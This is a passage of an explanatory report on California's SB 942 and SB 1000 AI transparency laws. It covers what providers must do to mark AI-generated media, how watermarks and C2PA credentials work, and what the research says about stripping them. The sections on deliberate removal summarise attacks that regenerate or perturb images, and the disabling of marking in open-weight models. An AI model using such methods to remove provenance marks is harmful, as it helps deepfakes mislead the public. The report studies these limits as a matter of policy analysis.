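# Watermarking and detection under California's SB 942: the debate over technical feasibility

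## What the law requires, and what "technically feasible" means in it

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, is a 2024 state law that requires companies with large generative AI systems to put a hidden mark of origin in the images, video and audio those systems make, and to give the public a free tool that reads the mark. Trade associations, researchers and the Legislature's own staff have argued since 2024 over whether current technology can do this. Lawmakers addressed part of this doubt by making some of the duties apply only as far as they are "technically feasible".

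Becker was concerned about deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated pictures or recordings of people. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing on the bill, cites the sexual images of Taylor Swift that had spread across social media that January, fake nudes that school students had made of their classmates, and robocalls that imitated Joe Biden and told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. It also warns that people will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Becker argued that AI output would soon be too realistic for anyone to spot unaided, so the companies that make the tools should label it at the source.

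### Three duties

The law applies to a "covered provider", which in the 2024 text meant anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California and has over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) gave these providers three technical duties.

One requirement was that the provider offer users a manifest disclosure, a visible or audible label saying that the content is AI-generated. Users could decline it.

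The law requires a latent disclosure, which is origin information that software can read but a person does not notice. It must name the provider and the system, and include the system's version number, a unique identifier, and the date and time at which the system made or changed the content. The disclosure can hold these details itself or link to a permanent web page that lists them. The provider's own tool must be able to detect the disclosure, which must also be consistent with "widely accepted industry standards" and "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible".

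The law also requires providers to offer a detection tool. The tool must be free and open to the public, accept either an uploaded file or a web address, and let other software query it automatically. It must show any information it finds about the system that made the file, but withhold anything that could identify the user. It only has to recognise the provider's own output, so someone with a suspicious video may have to try several companies' tools.

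Earlier drafts of SB 942 required more than the final law. The version before the Judiciary Committee also covered text, and a coalition of trade associations including TechNet told the committee that no existing program could watermark text. The final duties leave text out, although a company whose system only writes text still fits the definition of a covered provider, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains. The draft of 19 August 2024, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), also dropped a requirement that the mark and the tool show which parts of a file the AI had made. The bill had no opposition by the time it was signed, according to Senator Josh Becker's office in *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*.

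### One picture, three techniques

The owner of an image generator can make its pictures traceable in three main ways.

The owner can write the details into the file's metadata, which is descriptive data stored alongside the picture. Metadata has plenty of room for the company's name, the version, the time and the identifier, and any program that supports the format can display them. But if a user posts a screenshot of the bridge, the screenshot is a new file that contains the picture without the original metadata.

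A generator puts a watermark in the picture itself. It shifts the values of many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that the owner's software can detect. A screenshot copies the pixels, so it may also copy the pattern. The most disputed technical question about the law is how much more alteration a watermark can survive. A pattern this faint can usually hold little more than an identifier, so it helps that the law allows a link.

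Fingerprinting leaves the picture unchanged. The owner's software computes a short code from what the bridge looks like and stores it in a database with the details. When somebody uploads the screenshot, the software computes a code for it and searches for a close match. There is no mark to strip out, but the owner has to keep a record of everything the system ever made, and only someone with access to the database can search it.

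The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed versions of all three and a fourth method, detectors that use statistical quirks in content to guess whether AI generated it, without help from whoever made it. SB 942 does not depend on such guesses, because a provider's tool can look for a mark that the provider put there.

The law doesn't specify a technique, but it requires providers to include the disclosure *in* the content. Metadata and watermarks both meet that requirement, and the 2024 definition of provenance data (information about where a file came from and how it has changed) explicitly included both. A fingerprint doesn't change the file, so it probably isn't enough on its own, though it may be a useful backup for the detection tool. Metadata can easily hold all the information the disclosure must contain, but it is easy to remove. A watermark is harder to remove but has trouble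 holding that much information. A provider trying to meet both requirements will likely use the two together.

### Dates and penalties

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 942 on 19 September 2024, and it was to take effect on 1 January 2026. AB 853, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that Newsom approved on 13 October 2025, delayed the start to 2 August 2026. California chose that date to coincide with the European Union's own rules, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

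AB 853 also extended the law to other businesses. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must check what people post for provenance data in a recognised format and show users what they find. From the same date, sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer ones that leave out the marks. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must build in a latent disclosure for genuine recordings.

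Becker's follow-up bill, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, so the original wording was in force for about two months. The text published by CalMatters (2026) allows anyone who sued under the original wording in that time to continue only if the conduct would also violate the new version.

A violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a single failure would cost $150,000 over thirty days and about $1.8 million over a year. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can bring the case, and if they win, the provider also pays their legal costs. It is unclear from the text whether a thousand unmarked images in one day count as one violation or a thousand. If they count as one, the largest AI companies could easily afford the penalty, but a hobbyist could not. The penalty now matters to hobbyists because SB 1000 deleted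 the million-user threshold. Senate staff said the aim was to reach people who download open-source systems and modify them.

### What SB 1000 did to the wording

SB 1000 dropped the manifest disclosure. Becker argued that visible labels lead people to assume anything without one is authentic, and staff reported concerns that labels would be easy to fake. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group that otherwise liked the bill, objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for a consumer to learn where something came from. The objection has merit, at least until platforms start displaying the hidden data in 2027.

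The latent disclosure survived, with its conditions rearranged:

| Part of the duty | SB 942, as signed in 2024 | After SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Including a hidden mark at all | No condition | Where technically feasible |
| The listed contents | Where technically feasible and reasonable | Where technically feasible |
| Being hard to remove | Where technically feasible | Where technically feasible, and now hard to tamper with as well |
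| Working with the provider's tool | No condition | Where technically feasible |
| Fitting industry standards | No condition | Where technically feasible |

A single feasibility condition now applies to the whole list of what the mark must show. The mark must now also show whether the system created the content or only altered it and, from 2029, whether the system is mainly assistive technology for disabled people. The duty to mark content now extends to content that a system alters, apart from minor edits.

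The duty to embed a mark is looser than in the 2024 text, which applied the condition "to the extent technically feasible" to only two of the four criteria and required some mark unconditionally. Under that text, a provider that could find no workable mark for an unusual audio format was in breach. The condition now covers the duty itself, so that provider has a defence. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), nonetheless lists this duty, with its feasibility condition, as unchanged.

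The law became stricter in one place by dropping the words "and reasonable." They are absent from the draft of 19 August 2024 but appear in the final bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), so they were added in the only amendment in between, on 23 August. The draft of SB 1000 dated 9 June 2026 removed them, and Becker gave no reason for this in the statement accompanying the bill. Under the earlier wording, a company with a live voice tool could have argued that stamping every two-second clip with a time and an identifier was possible but far too burdensome for the benefit. That argument is now much harder to make, since "technically" suggests that cost is not a consideration. The change affects only the listed contents, because the permanence requirement was never qualified by "reasonable."

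The new layout makes it less clear what a provider owes if it can meet only three of the four criteria. The provider must, as far as is technically feasible, include a disclosure that "meets all of the following criteria". The more natural reading seems to be that the provider must do as much as it can, since "to the extent" is language of degree. But a lawyer for the provider might argue that it owes nothing, because a disclosure meeting *all* of the criteria is not feasible. The 2024 text left no room for this argument because it set out each condition separately.

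### The best mark available, or any mark in common use?

Neither the 2024 law nor SB 1000 defines "technically feasible", and the omission matters when a provider is sued. Suppose a county counsel sues a small image service that attaches a metadata record of a kind many providers use. The record meets a recognised standard and contains everything on the list, but it disappears when anyone takes a screenshot. Another company licenses a watermark that survives screenshots, and the small service has not bought it.

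On a demanding reading, the service has broken the law. A mark that was harder to remove existed and the service could have used it, so using it was feasible. The Legislature's findings at the start of SB 1000 give this reading some support. They refer to provenance information that is "resilient to common transformations to the extent technically feasible over time", which suggests a standard that rises as the technology improves. Senator Josh Becker's office, in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), likewise expected the marks to become more detailed and more resilient over time.

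On a relaxed reading, the service complies because it did what the industry does. The law's wording also supports this reading, since the disclosure has to fit "widely recognized industry standards" and the strongest method in some laboratory may not be part of any such standard. When Becker extended the law to small developers, the justification was that current provenance standards cost little to implement compared with building a model. It would be strange to include small developers for that reason and then hold them to whatever the best-funded company can manage.

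The relaxed reading makes the permanence criterion redundant, because if any mark in common use were enough, the standards criterion would have been sufficient by itself. The demanding reading goes too far if it obliges a provider to adopt a method that is incompatible with every standard, or that a competitor refuses to sell. A reading that gives effect to each criterion would require the most durable mark, or combination of marks, that the particular provider can get and that works with a recognised standard. The image service would probably fail that test, since it could have kept its metadata and added the watermark, but a court could reasonably disagree.

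The EU's AI Act gives more guidance. Marking must be robust as far as technically feasible, "taking into account available techniques or a combination of such techniques", and providers should look to the "generally acknowledged state-of-the-art", according to a passage that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in 2024. California's lawmakers had this language available and used only the part about technical feasibility. They may have left out the rest because they wanted a weaker requirement, but the omission may not reflect any such intent.

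The law also doesn't say who decides what is technically feasible. Under the April 2024 version of the bill, the California Department of Technology could have adopted regulations and would have reviewed the law at least every two years to keep up with changes in technology and standards. The version Newsom signed dropped both provisions, and SB 1000 did not restore them. No agency is responsible for listing acceptable marks or announcing when a mark is no longer adequate. Providers therefore make the first judgment, and they have an obvious interest in concluding that little is feasible. If there are lawsuits, judges will decide the question case by case.

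## Whether a hidden mark can be made hard to remove

SB 942 requires a mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The trade associations that opposed the bill in 2024 argued that no company can meet this requirement, because people can remove the existing marks without visibly damaging the picture.

The conclusion is too strong, because the duty applies only to the extent technically feasible. But the middle step still matters, because if anyone can remove any mark in seconds, the duty achieves very little, and a provider could defend almost any weak mark as the best available.

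### The objections of 2024

TechNet (2024), a technology trade association, and three other industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 9 April that watermarking was "incredibly unreliable and in many cases easy to break". They said that University of Maryland researchers had broken every method then available. TechNet (2024) repeated the objection to two Assembly committees in June. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that the technology was "in its infancy".

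TechNet wanted lawmakers to rely on telling consumers about AI content until watermarking matured. Two years later, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), TechNet praised SB 1000 for preferring hidden marks to "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements". These positions are nearly opposite, and it's hard to read both as purely technical judgments.

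TechNet didn't name the Maryland study, but it was almost certainly *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* by Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), who proved a limit on how reliably a detector can find marks that change a picture only slightly. Once somebody has reprocessed the pictures with an AI image model, the rate at which the detector misses marked pictures and the rate at which it flags unmarked ones must add up to at least a certain minimum. That minimum depends on how different the marked and unmarked pictures were to begin with. It is close to 1, the same as random guessing, when the mark changes almost nothing, but it drops towards zero as the mark changes more, so the proof sets no useful limit for marks that change a picture a lot.

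Their experiments on 100 photographs fit this pattern. After reprocessing, detecting several faint marks was close to guesswork. Reprocessing didn't work on Tree-Ring, a mark that alters the picture much more, so the researchers developed a different attack that did. That attack worked on another mark, StegaStamp, only when it changed the picture enough that people might notice.

TechNet's summary went further than the research. Saberi and colleagues broke only a handful of the published methods and concluded that designing a robust watermark was "challenging, but not necessarily impossible".

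### How a learned watermark works

The strongest current watermarks come from machine learning. Google's SynthID is a well-documented example. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe in *SynthID-Image* how they built it at Google DeepMind. Google has used it on more than ten billion images and video frames.

The system has two neural networks. An encoder adds the mark to a finished picture while barely changing how it looks, and a decoder classifies pictures as marked or unmarked. Engineers train the two together. The encoder marks a picture, the training software edits the result at random, for instance by cropping or compressing it, and the decoder has to distinguish it from an edited picture with no mark. The software then adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, while keeping the visible difference between the original and marked pictures within a limit the engineers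 set.

The decoder produces a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which a picture counts as marked. A lower threshold catches more damaged marks but also flags more pictures that never had one. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate. Engineers usually set the false positive rate first, say at one unmarked picture in a thousand, and then measure how many marked pictures they can still detect.

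A watermark's robustness, invisibility and message length trade off against each other. A stronger pattern survives more editing but is easier to see. A longer message must fit in the same faint pattern, so each part gets less protection. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, carries 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. That is about seventeen letters of plain text, enough for an identifier or a short link. Assembly staff pointed out in 2024 that a provider could repeat a short link many times across a picture, so that cropping would leave some copies intact.

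Some images, such as flat logos and nearly uniform backgrounds, also lack the texture to hide a watermark. Gowal and colleagues note that a company can decide not to watermark them. Under SB 942, the company would presumably still have to attach metadata, which works equally well on a logo.

### Ordinary edits

Most people who repost an AI picture aren't trying to hide where it came from. They crop it, add a caption, put a filter on it, or send it through an app that compresses it. A hidden mark survives these changes much better than it survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

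Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 photographs, marked them with SynthID-O and seven rival models, and applied 30 common kinds of edit. They set each model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. With edits of random strength, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of its marks. With every edit at its harshest setting it detected 99.72%, while the next best model, WAM from Meta, managed 83.37%. The overall figures hide large differences between kinds of edit:

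| Edits at their harshest | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 kinds | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 67% |
| Spatial changes, such as rotating and cropping | 99.97% | 76.04% | about 16% |
| Several edits combined | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 27% |
| Added noise | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |

StegaStamp withstands noise perfectly but mostly fails when the picture's angle or size changes, so calling a watermark "robust" is almost meaningless without listing the edits it survives. Human raters also noticed StegaStamp's mark most often.

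Google tested its own product here and chose the edits, so an outside result would carry more weight. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing one for the field as a whole. It tested 32 watermarking methods against 34 kinds of edit and attack, using 2,000 source images. Many of the modern methods tolerated moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops, but many otherwise strong marks failed when the image was rotated by an odd angle.

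SB 942 also requires the mark to convey specific information, so the tool must be able to read the mark as well as detect it. When Gowal and colleagues combined several edits at their harshest, the decoder read 89.46% of SynthID-O's individual bits correctly. That is an average of about 14 wrong bits out of 136, enough to break a link. They measured this without error correction, which stores a message with some redundancy so that software can repair damage. Error correction would help, but it would use up part of an already short message. Across all 30 edits at their harshest, the average was fewer than three wrong bits, which is far easier to repair.

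The best watermarks now survive ordinary edits, so the middle step of the opponents' argument no longer holds for them. Assembly staff nonetheless wrote in June 2026 that common screenshot and compression tools strip watermarks "relatively easily", repeating their 2024 analysis almost word for word. That is still a fair description of metadata and some older watermarks. A large provider that used it to justify having no watermark would have a weak argument, though a small one might reasonably reply that SynthID-O is only available through a partnership with Google.

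### Deliberate removal

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argued that no watermark can, in general, withstand a deliberate attempt to remove it. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the content, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold.

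The argument starts with an attacker who asks an AI system for a picture of a flooded street and will accept any equally good picture in place of the one it returns. Marked pictures can only be a small share of the good pictures that fit the request, because otherwise the detector would often flag pictures that nobody had marked. So an attacker who can keep moving from one good picture to another for long enough will almost certainly reach one without a mark.

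The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed version is as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that a long series of them can reach a wide range of good results. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or need to know which watermark is present. Zhang and colleagues argued that both assumptions already held in several settings in 2023, and that they would become easier to satisfy as AI models improved.

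The theorem is less useful to an attacker who needs to keep one particular picture, such as someone trying to pass off a fake that has already circulated as a genuine photograph. The argument allows the picture's content to change, and a changed picture would no longer match the one that circulated. This is hardly an obstacle for someone making a new fake.

In more recent tests of actual attacks, Abud and colleagues also found no method that withstood every attack. The most damaging attacks used an AI model to redraw the picture, which replaces most of the original signal. Marks that a provider adds to a finished picture, as Google does with SynthID, were especially vulnerable as a class. Marks that a system builds in while it generates the picture did much better, and Abud and colleagues recommend them wherever a company can use them. *MarkNull* (2026) tested Google's deployed watermark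 on 20 pictures and reported that it failed badly against the stronger removal attacks. That sample is too small to give a reliable failure rate, but it does show that the mark isn't "permanent".

Google added its SynthID mark after generation because a mark built into the generation process is tied to one model, so a company with many models would need many detectors. SynthID's encoder works on pictures from any of them. If the law requires the most durable mark a provider can get, a company that could build its mark into generation might have to explain why it did not.

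Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make the important attacks on SynthID difficult and expensive. One defence they mention is limiting how often anyone can query the detector, since an attacker who can check each attempt can tell when one has worked. SB 942 weakens this defence by requiring providers to make their detection tools public, though a cap on queries would probably still be lawful.

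The opponents were right about determined attackers, but their conclusion doesn't follow. Zhang and colleagues themselves think weak marks are useful because they make misinformation more expensive and less convenient to produce. Good watermarks can also withstand the "common transformations" that SB 1000's findings mention. The duty itself covers more than those transformations, and providers would have to rely heavily on the feasibility condition where their marks can't withstand a determined attacker.

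### Switching the mark off at the source

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and leave out the step that adds the watermark, so there is no mark to remove. This is easiest when the mark is added in a separate step after generation. In 2024, Assembly staff recognized that lawmakers could not require a marking function that nobody can remove from open-source software, because such software is by definition free to alter.

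Under SB 942, a provider that licensed its system had to require by contract that the licensee keep the marking function. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled it, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. According to TechInformed, government lawyers could seek a court order and legal costs against a licensee that kept using the system.

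Assembly staff described this as a "relatively light touch", and it would do little against somebody acting in bad faith. The provider has to find out first, and many people download open models without giving a name. Even then, revoking a licence doesn't delete the copy on the person's computer.

The June 2026 draft of SB 1000 made some of these limits explicit. Providers would have to act only against an "identifiable" licensee, and they would have no duty to monitor or investigate licensees' use of their systems. In return, the draft cut the time to respond from 96 hours to 72. TechNet still objected that it left model developers to police their customers, and asked for the law to bind licensees directly. The version Newsom signed in September has its own notice and reporting terms, and Morrison Foerster lists the licensee duties among the parts SB 1000 rewrote.

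Removing the million-user threshold probably matters more than any of these changes. Suppose somebody downloads an open image model, removes the marking, and opens a website where 40,000 people a month use it to make fake nudes. Under the 2024 text, the operator was too small to be a covered provider, and the state had to rely on the original developer noticing and revoking a licence. Now the operator may well be a covered provider, if altering the model counts as producing a system. They would then have to mark the images or face the daily penalty, and the state could act against them without relying on the developer's licence.

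The state still has to find violators, and SB 942 only covers systems that the public can use. A person who runs a modified model at home and posts the results has not made a system publicly accessible, so the marking duty doesn't apply to them, however much watermarking improves.

### Text, in hindsight

In April 2024, TechNet made the year's most categorical claim, that no program could watermark text. It repeated the claim in an undated alert urging legislators to vote no. By June, the coalition had softened the claim, calling the requirement "nearly impossible to comply with". Assembly staff accepted that marking text was not yet feasible at scale.

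The April claim was false when TechNet made it. Five months earlier, Zhang and colleagues had tested their attack on three text watermarks, which they chose because the code was publicly available. One makes a language model slightly favour certain words, and the favoured set changes as the text goes on. A detector checks whether the text contains more of those words than would be expected by chance.

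The softer claim was more reasonable. Zhang and colleagues removed all three marks with little loss of quality. For the word-favouring scheme, the average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations above the score expected for unmarked text, just below a common threshold for detection. Some text can't carry a mark at all, because when a question has only one correct answer in one correct format, the model has no freedom to choose its words. No one could have obeyed a law that required a nearly permanent mark on every AI-written sentence.

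Lawmakers could have put text under the same feasibility condition as images and audio instead of excluding it. By October 2025, Google's SynthID covered text as well as images, audio and video. By August 2026, Anthropic was marking text to comply with the EU's rules. California had excluded text based on what the industry said it could do in 2024, and had dropped the review every two years that might have reopened the question.

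### Becker's own assessment

In his statement for the June 2026 hearing on SB 1000, Becker made part of his former opponents' case. He said that some marking methods "aren't yet robust enough to withstand adversarial exploitation" and that some could not withstand certain ordinary changes either, such as file compression and added noise.

The research supports what Becker said about adversaries. His remarks about compression and noise describe the weaker methods, since SynthID-O and several of its rivals handle both almost perfectly. In a lawsuit, a provider whose mark disappears under ordinary compression could cite Becker's statement in its defence, and the court would then have to ask whether the provider could have used a better mark.

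## Whether the law can rely on C2PA and other standards

A hidden mark is of little use to the public if only the company that made it can read it, so SB 942 requires the disclosure to fit a standard. SB 1000 changed the wording of this requirement to "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards". The law doesn't name a standard, as TechInformed notes, but the debate has mostly been about the specification of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began work on it in 2021. The coalition now has over 300 members, and anyone can use the specification for free.

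### How a Content Credential works

C2PA's records are called Content Credentials, and *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) describes their parts. A picture of a collapsed bridge that somebody makes with an AI image generator can serve as an example.

The generator's software first writes a record of the picture's origin, with statements such as which system created it, when, and that the system was an AI. The C2PA specification defines 20 standard kinds of statement and lets companies add their own, so the record can hold all the information SB 942 requires.

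The software then computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's exact data, and puts it in the record. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so the record matches this file and no other. (A fingerprint works the other way round, since it should barely change when the picture barely changes.)

Next, the software signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the record since.

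A signature is only useful to someone who knows whose it is. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for signers, issues a certificate linking the signing key to the generator's owner. C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it trusts. Web browsers check secure websites in much the same way.

When a viewer opens the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer's authority on the list. If all three checks pass, the file has not changed since the signer signed it. The record may still be false, as C2PA itself stresses, because a company can sign a false statement. This matters less for SB 942 than for news photographs, since an AI company has little reason to lie about having made its own picture.

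### An edit, a screenshot and an upload

| What someone does with the bridge picture | What happens to the credential |
|---|---|
| Crops it in a program that supports C2PA | The program adds a new signed record and keeps the old one inside it |
| Crops it in a program that does not | If the record survives, the hash no longer matches and checking software reports a problem |
| Takes a screenshot | The screenshot is a new file with no record |
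| Uploads it to a platform that discards metadata | The posted copy has no record |

The second row shows what C2PA means by "tamper-evident". If someone changes the picture or the record, the two no longer match, and the change can be detected. A screenshot or an upload leaves no mismatch, and the copy looks like any file that never had a credential.

The law requires a mark that is "extraordinarily difficult to remove". C2PA's own explainer answers "Yes it can" to the question of whether the metadata can be removed, so a credential alone fails that criterion. It comes closer to meeting the words "or tamper with", which SB 1000 added, though strictly speaking it makes tampering obvious, not difficult. In August 2026 Senator Josh Becker's office promised "tamper-evident" information that "remains attached as it is shared online". Only "tamper-evident" is a fair description of C2PA.

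The policy analyst Dean Ball made the same criticism in 2024, in *California's Other Big AI Bill*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He called it "trivial" to remove or change C2PA metadata and gave screenshots as an example. Ball was writing about AB 3211, not SB 942. AB 3211 was a separate, more demanding bill by Assemblymember Wicks that would have required "maximally indelible" watermarks, a public database of fingerprints, and platform labels on everything users upload.

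His point about removing metadata still fully applies, because a screenshot drops the metadata no matter which bill required it. His point about changing metadata was wrong, or at least needed qualifying, because the signature no longer matches once the record is altered.

Ball also called AB 3211 a moving target. He asked whether every company would have to switch if a better method appeared six months after the industry settled on a standard. The same problem arises under SB 942 if a court interprets "technically feasible" to demand a lot of providers, although a provider could reply that the new method doesn't yet fit any recognised standard.

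Of Becker's objections, his warning about false security applies least to current California law. He feared that somebody would strip the mark from a fake and platforms would then label it authentic, but by his own account AB 3211 had a separate label for content with no watermark. Current law only requires platforms to show the data they find, so a stripped fake would get no badge. Some viewers might still take the lack of an AI label as a sign that the content is authentic, which was Becker's argument against visible labels.

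### Recovering a lost credential

C2PA addresses stripped metadata with what it calls a durable Content Credential. The provider keeps a copy of a picture's record in an online store and embeds an identifier in the picture as a watermark. If a screenshot removes the record but not the watermark, checking software can read the identifier and use it to retrieve the record through a lookup service. If the watermark is also lost, the software can compute a fingerprint of the picture and search for a similar one. Fingerprints give only near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

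Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested this fix in April 2025, when they reviewed AB 853. It suits SB 942 well because the law lets a provider convey the required details through a link. But it only works if the watermark is still readable, and it also depends on things outside the image itself.

The provider must store the record and keep it available for as long as the picture circulates. C2PA doesn't run a central store. If a small image service closes, its watermarks no longer lead to a record, which is hard to reconcile with the law's requirement of a "permanent internet website". The checking software must also know which watermark to look for and where to send the identifier. C2PA keeps a public list of watermarking methods that can include the lookup address. Its members are still testing ways to find the right service without that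 list.

Even a successful recovery proves less than an intact credential does. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) examined 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from a file's credential, watermark and fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence. In each of those, either the file still had a valid credential with a matching hash, or a watermark led to a stored credential whose hash matched the file. A picture that has lost only its metadata can pass the second test, but a screenshot can't, because its data differ from the signed file's.

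Unless the mark was forged, the recovered record would still be good evidence that the bridge picture originally came from that generator, but it would not show that the picture is unchanged. That is mostly acceptable for SB 942, since the law is about where content came from. A newspaper checking a photograph would also need to know whether it had been altered.

Young and colleagues write that legislators have called for measures that are "not technically feasible", citing California's requirement of near-permanence. They acknowledge that the requirement applies only as far as it is feasible, so they are criticizing the law's ambition more than the duty itself. Microsoft, which the law covers, benefits from such a finding. But it also co-founded C2PA, so its admission that credentials are easy to strip is more credible. The study recommends that AI companies use signed credentials and watermarks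 together where they can.

### What platforms do to credentials

In October 2025 reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube labeled the video, putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see.

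One video is a small test, but these platforms process uploads automatically, so the result is reasonable evidence of how they treated similar files at the time. Some of the companies can't easily blame inexperience, since Google and Meta sit on C2PA's steering committee, and TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use credentials to label AI video. Some Sora videos also had no credential to begin with, because the version for software developers didn't add one.

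The news site Indicator ran a larger test in 2026, its second. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, it posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools to five platforms that had promised to label AI content:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about one third |
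| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025. The Post checked whether the credential was still there after posting, while Indicator checked whether a label appeared. A platform can read a credential, add a label and then delete the credential, so Indicator's figures don't mean that two thirds of credentials survive on LinkedIn.

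Some of the failures started with the generators. Meta's AI tool didn't seem to add Content Credentials, although the company sits on the steering committee. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator the results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Brendan Quinn, who runs the International Press Telecommunications Council, an industry standards body, said platforms had the talent to adopt C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will.

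Quinn is probably right about the talent, but platforms can't keep a credential valid just by leaving it alone. They routinely resize and recompress what people post, which breaks the hash even when the change is invisible, so the platform has to sign a new record describing what it did. From January 2027, AB 853 will require large platforms to retain provenance data to the extent technically feasible, which should reduce the biggest cause of loss in these tests. Screenshots will remain a problem, as will platforms with two million monthly users or fewer, which the requirement doesn't cover.

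### Unfinished standards and unread marks

The technology industry argued that California was moving too soon. In its September 2025 *Floor Alert*, TechNet urged legislators to vote against AB 853 because C2PA and similar groups were still developing their standards. It warned that "locking in rigid mandates" could undermine that work, and said it was premature to add requirements before SB 942 had taken effect.

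C2PA's specification was unfinished. Version 2.3, which Young and colleagues discuss, added security levels so that a checker can distinguish a record signed on a well-protected server from one signed on somebody's laptop. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper based on a longer security study, concludes that C2PA should not yet be used for high-stakes purposes such as journalism or legal evidence. This is a serious warning against treating a credential as proof, but a weaker reason to leave credentials off AI pictures, which would otherwise usually carry no information about their origin.

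TechNet's conclusion doesn't follow from its premise, because SB 942 doesn't require C2PA or any particular version of it. When C2PA revises its specification, a provider can adopt the new version without waiting for lawmakers.

In June 2026, Becker worried that AI companies could invent marks that no platform would read, so users would never see the information. In a statement that Assembly staff included in their analysis of SB 1000, he argued that AB 853 requires platforms to read only data that meets widely adopted standards, while SB 942 didn't require AI companies to use such standards.

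He overstated the gap, because the 2024 text did require a disclosure "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". But the platform duty is narrower. It covers specifications "adopted by an established standards-setting body", and a popular in-house method could arguably meet the first standard but not the second. His basic argument is still stronger than TechNet's, because people mostly see AI pictures on social platforms, and few will check a picture with several companies' tools to find out who made it.

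SB 1000 doesn't fully close the gap, because a company could still comply by using a mark that platforms have no duty to look for. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), the bill's new definition of provenance data refers to a standards-setting body, but the AI companies' duty refers only to "widely recognized industry standards".

### Whether SynthID counts

Google's SynthID watermark is an obvious test of the new wording. Its wide use seems a weak basis for calling it a recognised standard, though Google could argue otherwise. An industry standard normally means a shared specification, and only Google's own detector can read SynthID.

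Google has a better argument based on the word "interoperable." C2PA accepts proprietary watermarks as pointers to stored credentials, and anyone can submit a method for its public list. If a SynthID mark contains an identifier that leads to a C2PA record through C2PA's lookup system, other companies' software can use the result even if Google keeps the algorithm secret. Listing alone should not be enough to show that a watermark is interoperable, since C2PA reviews submissions mainly to keep out spam.

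Every provider faces a related difficulty, because SB 1000 requires "a latent disclosure" that meets *all* of the criteria, and neither metadata nor a watermark does so alone. If a court treats a credential and the watermark that links back to it as a single disclosure, the pair comes close to meeting them. This reading seems sensible, because otherwise the criteria would conflict and almost every provider would have to be excused under the feasibility condition.

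The European Union may do more than California to settle which standards count as recognised. Its AI Act requires AI companies to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and a Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content sets out how they can comply. In an announcement from Senator Becker's office, the three chairs of the working group on marking said that the Code's rules "are aligned with" California's and that the California law had helped them negotiate the Code. Becker's office had reason to publicise agreement, though, and aligned rules can still differ. The EU's rules also cover text, for example.

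Still, a company selling in both places will want one marking system. It will probably design that system for Europe, where fines can reach 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with $5,000 a day in California. Methods accepted under the Code will then have a good claim to be "widely recognized" in California too.

### The privacy objection

A standard that records where files come from can also expose the people who make them. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a 2026 report by WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports AI transparency rules, describes a documentary filmmaker whose editing software asks for her name when she installs it. By default, the software adds her account details to the credential of every file she exports. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip anonymously to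 a press freedom group, but the file's credential contains her name.

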